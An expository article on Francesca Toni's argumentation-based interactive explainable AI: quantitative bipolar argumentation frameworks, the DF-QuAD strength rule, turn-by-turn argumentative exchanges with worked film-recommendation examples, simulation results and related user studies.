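# Francesca Toni on explanation as an exchange of arguments between people and AI

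## Why Toni treats explanation as an argument, and how each side's reasoning is represented

Explainable AI is research into ways of giving people the reasons for a model's output, such as a refused loan or a recommended film. Francesca Toni, Professor in Computational Logic at Imperial College London, works on a version in which the person and the machine exchange arguments about the output until they agree or stop. She leads Imperial's Computational Logic and Argumentation research group and is the founding leader of its Centre for eXplainable AI. Her wider field, computational argumentation, studies how programs can reach conclusions by weighing arguments for and against a claim.

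Toni uses "arguing" in a friendly sense. Her example, which Silverman reported in *Machines we can trust, learn from and collaborate with*, is two friends deciding whether to see a film. One is against it because of some bad reviews, and the other replies that a friend thought it was great. "As humans we are quite used to arguing," she told Silverman, so building explainable AI on argumentation seems natural to her. This is a motive for the research, and it doesn't establish whether people will find a machine's arguments easy to follow.

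Since 2021 the European Research Council has funded the work through ADIX (Argumentation-based Deep Interactive eXplanations), a project that runs until 2026. Its goal is a kind of explanation that people can question step by step, with their feedback then serving to refine the AI's outputs. Imperial College London lists three aims for it:

1. Define "argumentative abstractions" of AI methods that learn from data, meaning translations of a model's inner workings into arguments from which explanations can be drawn.
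2. Generate explanatory exchanges between people and machines out of those abstractions.
3. Develop "argumentative wrappers" from human feedback, which is the part of the plan concerned with correcting outputs.

The project's two test areas are healthcare and law. Since 2020, Toni has also held a research chair co-sponsored by the bank JP Morgan. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Francesca Toni* describes the chair's purpose in similar terms, as moving beyond explanations that go only from machine to human.

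### The complaint against static explanations

Most explanation methods in use are one-way. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how far it pushed the output up or down. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant had earned £5,000 more. In her Rome seminar *Argumentation-based Interactive Explanations*, Toni (2023) classed both as "one shot/zero knowledge" explanations, which focus on the inputs that contributed to a decision. She contrasted them with "mechanistic" explanations, which reflect how the system gets from inputs to decision.

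*Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) develops the alternative most fully. It opens with the example of a system that recommends a film and lists the evidence for and against it, drawn from features of the input. A user may disagree with how the list treats a feature. For example, the director's name might count in the film's favour when the user doesn't care about directors. The user may also reject the recommendation itself. The explanation gives the user no way to raise either objection.

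A second complaint is that static explanations lack depth. Suppose a system that aggregates film reviews recommends a film. An argument $m_1$ supports this recommendation, $e$, and another argument $m_2$ supports $m_1$. A static explanation shows the user only $m_1$, so a user who doubts $m_1$ can't find out what supports it. In an interactive explanation, the user could add an argument $h_1$ against $e$, or $h_2$ against $m_1$, and the machine could reply with $m_2$. Rago and colleagues treat the whole process as resolving a conflict between two parties.

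The word "static" is a little unfair to the older methods, since a user can change the input and ask again. Toni had already studied that weaker kind of interaction in 2022 work with Guilherme Paulino-Passos, which treats interactive explanations as non-monotonic reasoning, where new information can overturn earlier conclusions. *On Monotonicity of Dispute Trees as Explanations for Case-Based Reasoning* (2022), by Paulino-Passos and Toni, gives a credit example. A 50-year-old with an income of £50,000 gets a loan, and the counterfactual explanation is that a 75-year-old on £43,000 would not. If that is the smallest change that alters the outcome, an applicant in between, aged 65 and earning £45,000, should still get the loan. The user tries this and the system refuses. Each explanation looked reasonable alone, but the user has to withdraw what the first one seemed to imply. In this model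 the user can discover such a clash but cannot object to it, and Rago and colleagues say the 2022 work advocates interactivity without concrete suggestions for supporting it.

A 2012 precursor by Fan and Toni deals with disagreement but not explanation. In their method, two agents who propose different ways of reaching the same goal resolve their disagreement in a dialogue, exchanging rules and assumptions. Rago and colleagues also aim to resolve conflicts, but over a machine's output, and they use a form of argumentation in which arguments have degrees of strength.

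### Arguments, attacks and supports

To run such an exchange on a computer, one needs a representation of what each side thinks about the claim. The claim to be explained is the explanandum, written $e$. The simplest structure that Rago and colleagues use is a bipolar argumentation framework, or BAF. It has three components:

- a finite set of arguments;
- a set of attacks, each an ordered pair $(a, b)$ meaning that $a$ counts against $b$;
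- a set of supports, each an ordered pair $(a, b)$ meaning that $a$ counts in favour of $b$.

No pair may be both an attack and a support. The film reviews above form a small BAF with arguments $e$, $m_1$ and $m_2$, no attacks, and the supports $(m_1, e)$ and $(m_2, m_1)$. An argument can have any content, such as a sentence or a feature of the input, because the definition only concerns how arguments connect to each other.

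A BAF shows which arguments attack or support others, but not how strong anyone thinks they are. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) adds a base score for each argument, a number for how strong an agent takes it to be before considering any others. The 2023 paper also calls this number a "bias", in a neutral sense. In the film case, the machine's base scores might come from counting votes in reviews and the person's from personal taste. An argument's strength is its value after its attackers and supporters are taken into account.

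Three restrictions keep the frameworks on topic. The explanandum $e$ attacks and supports nothing, every other argument has a chain of attacks or supports leading to $e$, and no chain leads from an argument back to itself. The third restriction also makes the arithmetic easy because it guarantees that some arguments have no attackers or supporters, so one can start with those and work along the chains to $e$.

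Each side has a private framework, a QBAF that the other side does not see. Rago and colleagues assume that suitable private frameworks already exist. This is often plausible for a machine, since there are known ways to translate some recommender systems and neural networks into arguments, and in other systems the model is itself an argumentation framework. It is a much larger assumption for a person. They suggest that someone's framework might come from their knowledge, their biases or the regulations they expect the machine to obey, but deliberately leave aside how to obtain it. People do not ordinarily assign a score between 0 and 1 to every consideration, so the human QBAF is best read as a model of a person who reasons in this way.

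The two sides must also agree on how arguments relate. If both know arguments $a$ and $b$, then $a$ attacks $b$ for both or for neither. They can still differ over how good each argument is and which arguments they know.

### From base scores to strengths

Many rules exist for turning base scores into strengths. The examples in the 2023 paper all use DF-QuAD ("discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate"), which Rago, Toni and colleagues introduced in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (2016) to help with complicated decisions. All values lie between 0 and 1, and the rule has two steps.

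The first step combines all the attackers of an argument into one attacking force, and all its supporters into one supporting force. Two strengths $v_1$ and $v_2$ combine as

$$v_1 + v_2 - v_1 \cdot v_2.$$

Two attackers of strength 0.5 thus give a force of 0.75. A third value combines with that result in the same way, and so on, and the order makes no difference. With a single attacker, the force equals that attacker's strength, and with no attackers it is 0. Each additional attacker can raise the total but never push it past 1, so many mediocre arguments together can come close to the force of one excellent argument.

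In the second step the two forces pull on the base score. Write $v^0$ for the base score, $v^-$ for the attacking force and $v^+$ for the supporting force. The strength is

$$v^0 - v^0 \cdot (v^- - v^+) \quad \text{if } v^- \geq v^+,$$

$$v^0 + (1 - v^0) \cdot (v^+ - v^-) \quad \text{if } v^+ > v^-.$$

An argument's strength moves from its base score towards 0 if attack outweighs support, and towards 1 if support outweighs attack. The share of that distance it covers equals the gap between the two forces. With a base score of 0.8 and a gap of 0.5, the strength falls to 0.4 if attack is stronger and rises to 0.9 if support is. When the forces are equal, both formulas give the base score, so the strength doesn't jump as the balance shifts from one side to the other.

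The drawback of this last feature is that an argument with no attackers or supporters gets the same strength as one with an attack of 0.9 and a support of 0.9, although most people would call the second heavily contested. Readers have to look at the graph to see the difference. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) still uses the rule in its main experiments, and *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) uses it in its treatment of debates.

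Two agents may use different rules, or even different scales, so their raw strengths may not be comparable. Rago and colleagues therefore divide each agent's scale into negative, neutral and positive parts. An agent's stance on an argument is the part that contains the argument's strength. In their examples, strengths below 0.5 are negative, exactly 0.5 is neutral, and strengths above 0.5 are positive. A conflict exists when two agents take different stances on $e$. The division is coarse, as Rago and colleagues acknowledge, because 0.49 and 0.51 count as a disagreement while 0.51 and 1 do not.

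### The two starting positions

In the paper's main worked example, a machine and a person have different private frameworks for the same $e$, and both use DF-QuAD. The paper gives the letters no content, but $e$ could be "this film is worth seeing", $a$ a complaint about the plot, and $b$ praise for the acting. Both frameworks contain $a$, which attacks $e$, and $b$, which supports $e$. The machine's framework also contains $c$, which supports $a$. The person does not know $c$ but has $d$, which attacks $a$, and $f$, which supports $b$.

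| Argument | Relation | Machine's base score | Machine's strength | Person's base score | Person's strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e$ | explanandum | 0.7 | 0.336 | 0.6 | 0.712 |
| $a$ | attacks $e$ | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| $b$ | supports $e$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| $c$ | supports $a$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | – |
| $d$ | attacks $a$ | – | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $f$ | supports $b$ | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |

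Take the machine first. Nothing attacks or supports $b$ or $c$, so they keep their base scores of 0.4 and 0.6. Argument $a$ starts at 0.8 and has one supporter, $c$, so it covers 0.6 of the distance to 1:

$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.92.$$

The explanandum now faces an attack of 0.92 and has a support of 0.4. The gap is 0.52 in favour of the attack, and the base score of 0.7 shrinks by that proportion:

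$$0.7 - 0.7 \times 0.52 = 0.336.$$

This is below 0.5, so the machine's stance on $e$ is negative.

For the person, $d$ and $f$ keep their base scores of 0.6 and 0.5. Argument $a$ again starts at 0.8, but here it has an attacker in place of a supporter and drops to $0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.32$. Argument $b$ starts low, at 0.2, and $f$ lifts it to $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. Support for $e$ therefore exceeds attack by 0.28, which gives

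$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.28 = 0.712.$$

The person's stance is positive, and the two sides are in conflict.

The person and the machine reach different stances on $e$ because the person's framework contains arguments that the machine's lacks, above all $d$. Without $d$, the person's strength for $e$ would be 0.48, just inside the negative range. Without $f$, which the machine also lacks, it would be 0.528 and still positive. The machine was not more opposed to the film from the start, since its base score for $e$ is 0.7, higher than the person's 0.6, and both give the complaint $a$ a score of 0.8. If each framework contained only the arguments that both sides know, $e$ would come out at 0.42 for the machine and 0.24 for the person, and both stances would be negative.

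## Running an exchange turn by turn

The machine and the person hold opposite stances on $e$, and each knows arguments that the other lacks. Rago and colleagues propose a procedure for sharing those arguments, called an argumentative exchange (AX). The two sides build a third framework together, and each private framework grows in the process. When they stop, the shared framework is the explanation.

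### The procedure

Formally, an exchange of $n$ turns is a tuple

$$\langle B_0, \ldots, B_n,\; AG_0, \ldots, AG_n,\; \mathcal{C} \rangle.$$

Here $B_t$ is the exchange framework after turn $t$, and $AG_t$ is the set of agents as they stand at that point. $\mathcal{C}$ records which agent contributed each attack or support, and at which turn. The rules are as follows:

1. $B_0$ contains $e$ and nothing else.
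2. At each turn, agents add attacks or supports that their own private frameworks already contain. Nobody can remove anything or add the same relation twice.
3. The other side learns each addition. If the argument is new to an agent, it enters that agent's private framework with a base score of the agent's own choosing.
4. The exchange ends when all agents take the same stance on $e$, or when nobody has anything more to say.

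Agents tell each other their stances on $e$ so that they know whether a conflict remains, but they do not share scores. The exchange framework is a plain BAF, so the person can learn that $c$ supports $a$, but not that the machine gives $c$ a base score of 0.6. This lets agents with incomparable scales take part in the same exchange, but an agent never knows how close the other is to changing its stance.

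The procedure partly adapts a debate protocol from *Multiagent Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Dupuis de Tarlé, Bonzon and Maudet, 2022). In that protocol, a shared graph gives the issue under debate a public value, and agents add arguments to pull that value towards their own opinion. An AX has no public value, only each agent's private verdict. Like a debate, it must end because the agents know finitely many arguments. Together, the machine and the person in the example know five relations, so if they add at least one per turn, they will run out after at most five turns.

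### Turns 1 and 2

Turn 1 of the paper's example adds $a$, which attacks $e$, and $b$, which supports it. Both sides already knew both arguments, so the machine stays at 0.336 and the person at 0.712.

In turn 2 the machine contributes $c$, which supports $a$. This is new to the person, who has to give it a base score. Suppose the person finds it weak and chooses 0.2. The complaint $a$ now has an attacker, $d$, with strength 0.6, and a supporter with strength 0.2:

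$$0.8 - 0.8 \times (0.6 - 0.2) = 0.48.$$

The support for $e$ from $b$ is still 0.6, which exceeds the attack by 0.12, so the person's strength for $e$ falls to $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.12 = 0.648$. The conflict remains. (The paper prints 0.32 for $a$ here, which is its value before $c$ arrives, but the result of 0.648 requires 0.48.)

If the person finds $c$ entirely convincing and gives it a base score of 1, $a$ rises to 0.88 and $e$ drops to 0.432. Both stances are then negative, so the exchange is resolved. The person's stance turns negative once their score for $c$ passes about 0.56. The machine scores $c$ at 0.6, so a person who adopted the machine's score would also have reached a negative stance, at 0.48.

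So the same contribution can settle the matter or barely affect it. The definition of an exchange doesn't determine which, because Rago and colleagues leave the scoring of learned arguments open at this stage. That seems right for a general definition, but it means that how persuadable a person is depends largely on one number the definition doesn't set.

### Three ways of choosing what to say

The rules limit what an agent may add, and Rago and colleagues define behaviours for choosing among the permitted additions. An agent's behaviour depends on its side. The agent with the higher stance argues for $e$, and the one with the lower stance argues against it.

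An argument is "pro" $e$ if the chain from it to $e$ contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. In the example, $f$ is pro because it supports a supporter of $e$, and $d$ is pro because it attacks an attacker. The machine's $c$ is con because it supports an attacker. An argument with several chains to $e$ can be both pro and con.

Shallow behaviour means giving several direct reasons at once, up to a set maximum. Someone arguing for $e$ lists supporters of $e$, and someone arguing against it lists attackers. This comes closest to a static explanation. It could not have produced turn 2, since $c$ does not bear directly on $e$. It would also leave the person with nothing new to say, because $d$ and $f$ are both one step further away.

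An agent with greedy behaviour contributes the strongest argument that it has available for its side, going by the strengths in its private framework.

Counterfactual behaviour requires more calculation. For each available argument, the agent works out how far $e$ would move if it added that argument to the exchange, then contributes the one with the largest expected effect. Ideally it would use the other side's base scores, but it can't see them, so it approximates the other side's view by applying its own base scores to the arguments in the exchange framework.

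### Turn 3

In the earlier case where the person gave $c$ a score of 0.2, the machine has no arguments left, so the person moves next and can contribute either $d$ or $f$.

A greedy person picks $d$, because its strength is 0.6 and that of $f$ is 0.5.

A counterfactual person starts from the exchange framework, which contains $e$, $a$, $b$ and $c$. With the person's own base scores, $a$ comes to 0.84, $b$ to 0.2 and $e$ to 0.216. This is much lower than the person's actual 0.648 because $d$ and $f$ are missing from the exchange framework. Adding $d$ would lower $a$ to 0.48 and raise $e$ to 0.432, an effect of 0.216. Adding $f$ would raise $b$ to 0.6 and $e$ to 0.456, a larger effect of 0.24, so the counterfactual person picks $f$.

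Now the machine has to learn the argument. Suppose that it happens to give each one the same base score as the person does. After $d$, the machine's $a$ has an attacker and a supporter that are both at 0.6. They cancel out, $a$ returns to its base score of 0.8, and

$$0.7 - 0.7 \times (0.8 - 0.4) = 0.42.$$

The machine remains negative. After $f$, by contrast, the machine's $b$ rises from 0.4 to 0.7 while $a$ stays at 0.92:

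$$0.7 - 0.7 \times (0.92 - 0.7) = 0.546.$$

The machine's stance turns positive, and the exchange is resolved in the person's favour.

| Point in the exchange | Added | Machine's strength for $e$ | Person's strength for $e$ | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.336 | 0.712 | yes |
| Turn 1 | $a$, $b$ | 0.336 | 0.712 | yes |
| Turn 2, person scores $c$ at 0.2 | $c$ | 0.336 | 0.648 | yes |
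| Turn 3, greedy | $d$ | 0.42 | 0.648 | yes |
| Turn 3, counterfactual | $f$ | 0.546 | 0.648 | no |

The stronger argument thus had less effect. The person also underestimated the difference, expecting effects of 0.216 and 0.24, whereas in the machine's framework $d$ moves $e$ by 0.084 and $f$ moves it by 0.21. $d$ has less effect than the person expected because $c$, which shields the complaint $a$ from $d$, carries far more weight in the machine's framework than in the person's.

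How far this generalizes depends on how the machine scores what it learns. On its own, $f$ changes the machine's stance only if the machine scores it above about 0.39, and $d$ only if it scores above about 0.74. A machine that gave $f$ a score of 0.3 and $d$ a score of 0.8 would end at 0.462 after the counterfactual choice and at 0.532 after the greedy one, so the greedy person would have done better. The counterfactual rule is a good guess about how the other side will respond when the two sides weigh arguments similarly, but the definitions don't require them to.

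The greedy person can still win after turn 3 by adding $f$ at turn 4. If the machine gives $f$ a score of 0.5, that would take the machine to 0.63. Because $d$ has already been added, any score for $f$ above about 0.19 would change the machine's stance. In this example, greedy behaviour takes one extra turn.

### Stopping at the first agreement

Agreement ends an exchange even if the agents still have relevant things to say. This matters in the other branch of turn 2, where the person scores $c$ at 1 and both sides end up negative. The person never mentioned $d$ or $f$. If they had shared both and the machine had scored them as before, the machine would have risen to 0.63 and become positive, while the person stayed at 0.432. The two would then have swapped sides and would know the same arguments, so nothing either could say would end the conflict.

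Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026) study a more general form of this problem in *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*. They consider sequences of QBAFs in which a claim's strength can cross a threshold several times as arguments arrive, which they call oscillation. In their opening example, which also uses DF-QuAD, the strengths of two arguments fall below a threshold of 0.2 when one new argument is added and rise back above it when another is added. They can rule out oscillation for growing frameworks only in simple cases, mainly when new arguments neither attack nor support existing ones. That guarantee doesn't apply to an AX, where every new argument has to lead to $e$. They also show that steadily strengthening a single argument can first raise and then lower the strength of a claim that it reaches by more than one route.

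An exchange is therefore certain to stop, but it can be resolved before all the relevant arguments have been made. I expect this to matter most when the person stops arguing early out of deference to the machine, because the machine then never receives the arguments that would have changed its output.

Agreement may also be the wrong place to stop. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, including Toni, 2023), the aim is for the person to understand the machine's decision from the machine's point of view, even if they still think it wrong. The person opens with a query, the machine gives a supporting argument, both may offer counterarguments, and the dialogue ends when the person makes a move called "understand". An AX has no query or "understand" move. A person who wonders why the machine believes $a$ has to wait for it to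 bring up $c$ or else argue back. If the person follows the machine's reasoning but rejects it, the exchange is unresolved. This is reasonable for someone who wants to contest an output, since the disagreement stays on record, but it is a poor measure of whether they understood the explanation.

### Five properties

Rago and colleagues set out five properties that they want exchanges to have if these are to serve as explanations:

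- Connectedness: no argument in the exchange framework floats free of the rest, so nobody goes off topic.
- Acyclicity: no chain of attacks and supports leads from an argument back to itself.
- Contributor irrelevance: if two exchanges start with the same agents and end with the same exchange framework, each agent's final stance is the same in both, regardless of who contributed what and in which order.
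- Resolution representation: if an agent's stance on $e$ has risen, the exchange framework contains a pro argument, and if it has fallen, a con argument.
- Conflict representation: if the exchange ends unresolved, the exchange framework contains both pro and con arguments, so a reader can see that there was something to disagree about.

Connectedness and acyclicity hold for every exchange, because the exchange framework has to obey the same restrictions as the private ones.

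Rago and colleagues also present contributor irrelevance as holding for every exchange, but their proof assumes that an agent gives the arguments it learns the same base scores in the two exchanges being compared. This matters because an agent's strengths depend only on its final framework, which includes those base scores. In turn 2, the exchange framework contains $e$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ whether the person scores $c$ at 0.2 or at 1, yet the person is positive in one case and negative in the other. The property holds if each agent has a fixed rule for scoring new arguments. It would fail for a person who, as is fairly common, trusts the machine less after hearing a bad argument from it.

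Resolution representation depends on how agents compute strengths. Under DF-QuAD, a new supporter can't weaken the argument it supports, and a new attacker can't strengthen the argument it attacks. A change of stance therefore has a matching reason in the graph. With an arbitrary rule, an agent might become more favourable to $e$ after hearing only objections to it, and the explanation wouldn't account for the change.

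Conflict representation depends on what agents choose to say. The rules allow an exchange in which the machine lists its objections and the person, though unconvinced, stays silent. The exchange then ends unresolved and entirely one-sided, and a later reader can't tell why the person disagreed. To avoid this, both agents must have arguments for their own side and contribute them. If the whole conflict came from different base scores for $e$, with no arguments behind them, the exchange framework would contain no arguments that explain it.

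An exchange can meet all five requirements and still mislead the person about the machine's reasoning, for instance if the machine withholds its best argument against its own conclusion.

### What the model assumes about the two sides

The rules make agents truthful in the sense that they contribute only relations they hold themselves, but agents can still withhold others. Greedy and counterfactual agents select whatever helps their case, which is natural in a debate but less obviously good in a machine meant to explain itself.

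An agent also cannot take anything back. If the person realises halfway through that $d$ was a mistake, they cannot delete it or lower its base score. They can only hope that somebody attacks it, and an attack of strength 0.5 would still leave $d$ at 0.3. People often withdraw claims when they argue, so a system meant for conversation would probably need to let them.

Learning is also automatic. To imitate confirmation bias, Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues instead made it probabilistic, with agents at least as likely to learn an argument that favours their opinion as one that opposes it. An AX can produce much the same effect through base scores. If the person gives $c$ a score of 0, $c$ has no influence and the person's strength for $e$ stays at 0.712.

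The hardest assumption to defend is that both sides agree on what attacks and supports what. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues also assume this for attacks, and they say their model is normative and not meant to describe how people actually debate. Suppose the person scores $c$ at 0.6, as the machine does, but takes it as an attack on the complaint $a$. Their strength for $e$ would then rise from 0.712 to about 0.79. If they had given $c$ the same role as the machine does, their strength for $e$ would have dropped to 0.48 and resolved the exchange.

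There is some evidence that people read arguments differently. In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter (2017) recruited 69 people online, showed them one or both of two invented five-step dialogues about flu vaccines, and collected 40 usable responses to each dialogue. At each step, participants rated how far they agreed with every statement and said whether one statement was a reason for or against another. Their answers didn't always match the relations Polberg and Hunter intended, and some participants could see that two statements were connected but couldn't say how. Participants also drew on personal knowledge that they didn't necessarily disclose, and new, correct information didn't always change their beliefs.

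Polberg and Hunter call these results indicative, and their participants judged other people's arguments rather than defending their own. Some of the findings fit an AX. The data favoured frameworks with supports as well as attacks, and a low base score represents a belief that survives new information. Undisclosed knowledge is harder to fit, because an exchange can then end while the person still has reasons they haven't given. The disagreements over relations contradict the model's assumption that agents agree on them. Kori, Rago and Toni (2025) drop this assumption in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, so one agent's objection to a pizzeria, that it puts pineapple on its pizza, can be another's reason to go.

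## Measuring whether an exchange works

In the film example, the choice between two arguments decided whether the conflict ended at turn 3. To find out how much such choices matter in general, Rago and colleagues define four measures and apply them to thousands of simulated exchanges, none involving real people. Toni and her colleagues have also tested related systems on people, but those studies were about trust and understanding, not how conflicts end.

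### Four measures

Each measure summarises a batch of exchanges:

- Resolution rate: the share of exchanges that end in agreement.
- Contribution rate: the average number of attacks and supports in the final exchange framework, counting resolved exchanges only.
- Persuasion rate: for a given agent, the share of resolved exchanges that end at the stance which that agent held at the start.
- Contribution accuracy: for a given agent, the share of its contributions that were the best it could have made. The best contribution is the one that would move the other side's strength for $e$ furthest in the direction the agent wants.

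The exchange in which the person contributed $f$ at turn 3 was resolved, contained four relations, and ended at the person's original stance, so it raises the person's persuasion rate and lowers the machine's. The choice of $f$ was accurate because it moved the machine's strength for $e$ more than $d$ would have, so a greedy person who picked $d$ would have made an inaccurate contribution.

Measuring contribution accuracy requires access to the other side's private framework, which is easy in a simulation and impossible with a real person. An experimenter could work out the other three measures from a record of each side's contributions and declared stances.

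### How the simulation works

Rago and colleagues generate the material for each exchange at random:

1. They build a tree of 30 arguments with $e$ at the root and up to six arguments bearing directly on each one. Every argument except $e$ then has a 50% chance of an extra link to a random earlier argument.
2. They make half of the links attacks and the rest supports.
3. They give each agent 15 of the arguments, with random base scores.
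4. They assign each agent one of four strength rules: DF-QuAD, its predecessor QuAD, or two alternatives known as REB and QEM. The two agents may end up with different rules.
5. If the agents happen to agree on $e$, they start again.

The machine moves first and the two sides take turns. Each configuration has 1,000 runs, and different behaviours face the same set of frameworks.

The simulated person gives a random base score to every argument learned from the machine. To imitate confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, Rago and colleagues subtract a fixed offset from these scores. Since the machine argues only for its own side, this lowers the scores of the opposing arguments.

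The machine is simpler and gives every argument it learns the same base score, the learning constant $c$. A designer might set $c$ low for users who lack expertise and high for experts who are debugging the system. In the film example, $f$ would change the machine's stance at $c = 0.5$ but $d$ would not, while at $c = 1$ either would be enough. A constant is a crude way to learn, as Rago and colleagues accept, because good and bad arguments from the same person get the same score.

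### The five hypotheses

| | Machine | Person | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Shallow | Silent | Allowing more arguments raises resolution, contributions and accuracy | Held up to three arguments |
| H2 | Shallow | Silent | More confirmation bias lowers resolution | Held at first, then levelled off |
| H3 | Greedy | Counterfactual | Resolution is higher than with a shallow machine and a silent person | Held, except with a limit of three arguments |
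| H4 | Greedy | Counterfactual | A higher $c$ raises resolution and lowers contributions and persuasion | Held, except for contributions between $c = 0$ and $c = 0.5$ |
| H5 | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | Resolution and accuracy are higher than with a greedy machine | Held |

The shallow machine, which gives only direct reasons, resolved 5.4% of conflicts when allowed one argument and 13.9% when allowed four. Allowing a fifth left the rate almost unchanged, at 13.7%. Many machines had probably run out of direct reasons by then, since the resolved exchanges contained only 3.38 contributions on average when the limit was five. Rago and colleagues instead take the result as a limit on what direct reasons can achieve.

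Confirmation bias lowered the shallow machine's resolution rate further. With up to four arguments, the rate fell from 13.9% to 11.2% at an offset of −0.1, to 8.6% at −0.2 and to 5.3% at −0.4. The smaller drops are less certain than the paper suggests. It reports $p < 0.01$ for the drop from 13.9% to 11.2%, but a standard two-sample chi-squared test on 1,000 runs each gives about 0.07. A paired test might give a lower value, since the runs share frameworks. The overall fall from 13.9% to 8.6% is large enough that the choice of test doesn't matter.

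For the remaining tests, the offset stays at −0.2 and the person argues back, using the counterfactual behaviour. A greedy machine with $c = 0$ resolved 18.8% of these conflicts, more than twice the shallow machine's 8.6%. Its resolved exchanges were also longer, with 7.16 contributions from the two sides together, compared with 3.27 for the shallow machine. When Rago and colleagues limited the greedy machine to four arguments, its rate dropped to 11.9%. With three it was 9.8%, which is not significantly different from 8.6% ($p = 0.202$). Most of the greedy machine's advantage therefore seems to come from making more arguments, and little from choosing better ones.

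### Who gives way

Resolution rises steeply once the machine can learn. The greedy machine reached 42.2% resolution at $c = 0.5$ and 55.5% at $c = 1$. Its persuasion rate fell from 79.3% at $c = 0$ to 31.5% at $c = 0.5$ and 20.4% at $c = 1$.

The persuasion rate covers only resolved exchanges, so multiplying it by the resolution rate gives the share of all exchanges that end at the machine's first stance. In the other resolved exchanges, the machine changed its stance.

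| Machine | $c$ | Resolution rate | Machine's persuasion rate | All runs: ended at machine's first stance | All runs: machine changed stance | All runs: unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 18.8% | 79.3% | 14.9% | 3.9% | 81.2% |
| Greedy | 0.5 | 42.2% | 31.5% | 13.3% | 28.9% | 57.8% |
| Greedy | 1 | 55.5% | 20.4% | 11.3% | 44.2% | 44.5% |
| Counterfactual | 0.5 | 48.4% | 41.5% | 20.1% | 28.3% | 51.6% |

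A credulous machine gains agreement mostly by giving way. Raising $c$ from 0 to 1 increases the resolution rate by about 37 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the machine persuades the person falls slightly, from about 15% to 11%, probably because a machine that gives way early never finishes making its case. Resolved exchanges at $c = 1$ average only 5.24 contributions.

The counterfactual machine resolves more exchanges than the greedy one, entirely because it persuades the person more often. At the same $c$ of 0.5, it persuades the person in 20.1% of runs, against 13.3% for the greedy machine, and gives way about as often (28.3% against 28.9%). Its contribution accuracy is also higher, at 50.5% against 37.5%. This supports the lesson of the film example that the strongest argument isn't always the most effective, even when the two sides may use different strength rules.

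In the table, a machine with $c = 0$ changed its stance in about 4% of runs, although Rago and colleagues describe such a machine as unable to learn. A likely reason is that a new argument with a base score of 0 can still gain strength if the machine already holds an argument that supports it, and can then affect $e$. Their proof that arguments with a base score of 0 have no effect covers only those with no attackers or supporters.

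### Agreement and correctness

None of the four measures takes into account who was right, so a person who abandons a correct view counts as a success for the machine, just as one who abandons a mistaken view does. Rago and colleagues couldn't have distinguished these cases in their simulation, because its arguments have no content and there is no fact about whether $e$ is true. They could have used a rough substitute for the truth, such as the stance an agent would take if it knew all 30 arguments, but they don't report one.

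This makes it hard to say which row of the table is best. The machine with $c = 1$ has the highest resolution rate, but it is also the easiest to persuade. Under DF-QuAD, one objection from the person reduces any argument without supporters to a strength of 0, whatever the objection says. Giving way is sensible when the person is the authority, for instance on their own taste in films, but dangerous when a loan applicant wants a favourable decision and the machine can't check what they say.

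Toni's more recent work proposes measuring things that a high resolution rate does not show. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) note that current benchmarks test isolated tasks, such as extracting arguments from a text, rather than interactions over several turns. They want evaluations to measure whether people and AI together make fewer errors than either does alone, and how easily people can find and correct mistakes. They also ask whether the system saves time, since inspecting and correcting a machine's arguments could take longer than doing the work oneself.

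### Explaining film recommendations to people

The earliest relevant user study predates argumentative exchanges. In *Argumentation as a Framework for Interactive Explanations for Recommendations* (2020), Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues built a film recommender that treats actors, genres and directors as arguments for or against the claim that a user will like a film. For example, if a user rated *My Fair Lady* highly, the system might infer that they like Audrey Hepburn and therefore recommend *Breakfast at Tiffany's*.

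They recruited 75 people on Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and asked them to rate films. The system then predicted which other films each person would like or dislike. Those who disagreed with a prediction, 51 people in all, saw explanations in two of three formats:

- a table of up to three actors, genres or directors that counted most;
- a short text that traced one chain of reasons;
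- a conversation that revealed the same chain step by step as the user asked for more.

Participants chose from nine descriptions of how the system worked, both before and after the first explanation. Significantly more of them picked the correct one afterwards ($p < 0.001$), and the explanation's format made no clear difference, but they didn't feel they understood the system any better. Their trust in it rose ($p = 0.017$), which is a little surprising because it had just misjudged their taste. They may have valued the chance to correct the mistake, but the study can't show this.

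Nineteen participants saw both the text and the conversation, and more of them preferred the text. Some said they wanted all the information up front. Eighteen of the 19 did use the conversation, making at least two moves in it. Rago and colleagues note that paid online workers have a reason to finish quickly, so the preference might not hold for people who care about the recommendation. Still, the result counts somewhat against the view that people want to argue with a machine. In a follow-up, *Argumentative explanations for interactive recommendations* (2021), Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues varied the explanations further and found that users generally preferred more information but had diverse tastes.

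### Testing whether dialogue improves understanding

Vasileiou and colleagues design their dialogues to produce understanding rather than agreement, so resolution rate would be the wrong test. In simulations, they measure understanding as the overlap between the machine's knowledge base and what the person thinks it contains. The score averages the share of statements the two have in common and the share of basic facts both imply. Dialogue raised this overlap more than a single explanation did in nearly all of the 64 settings. In the largest setting, which also had the most conflict, dialogue raised it by 67.6% and a single explanation by 37.8%.

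They also recruited 97 people through the research platform Prolific for a study. Participants had to find out why a household robot called Roomie was offline. One group received a single explanation, while the other could ask the robot up to four ready-made questions and stop at any point. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions about the faults and rated their satisfaction.

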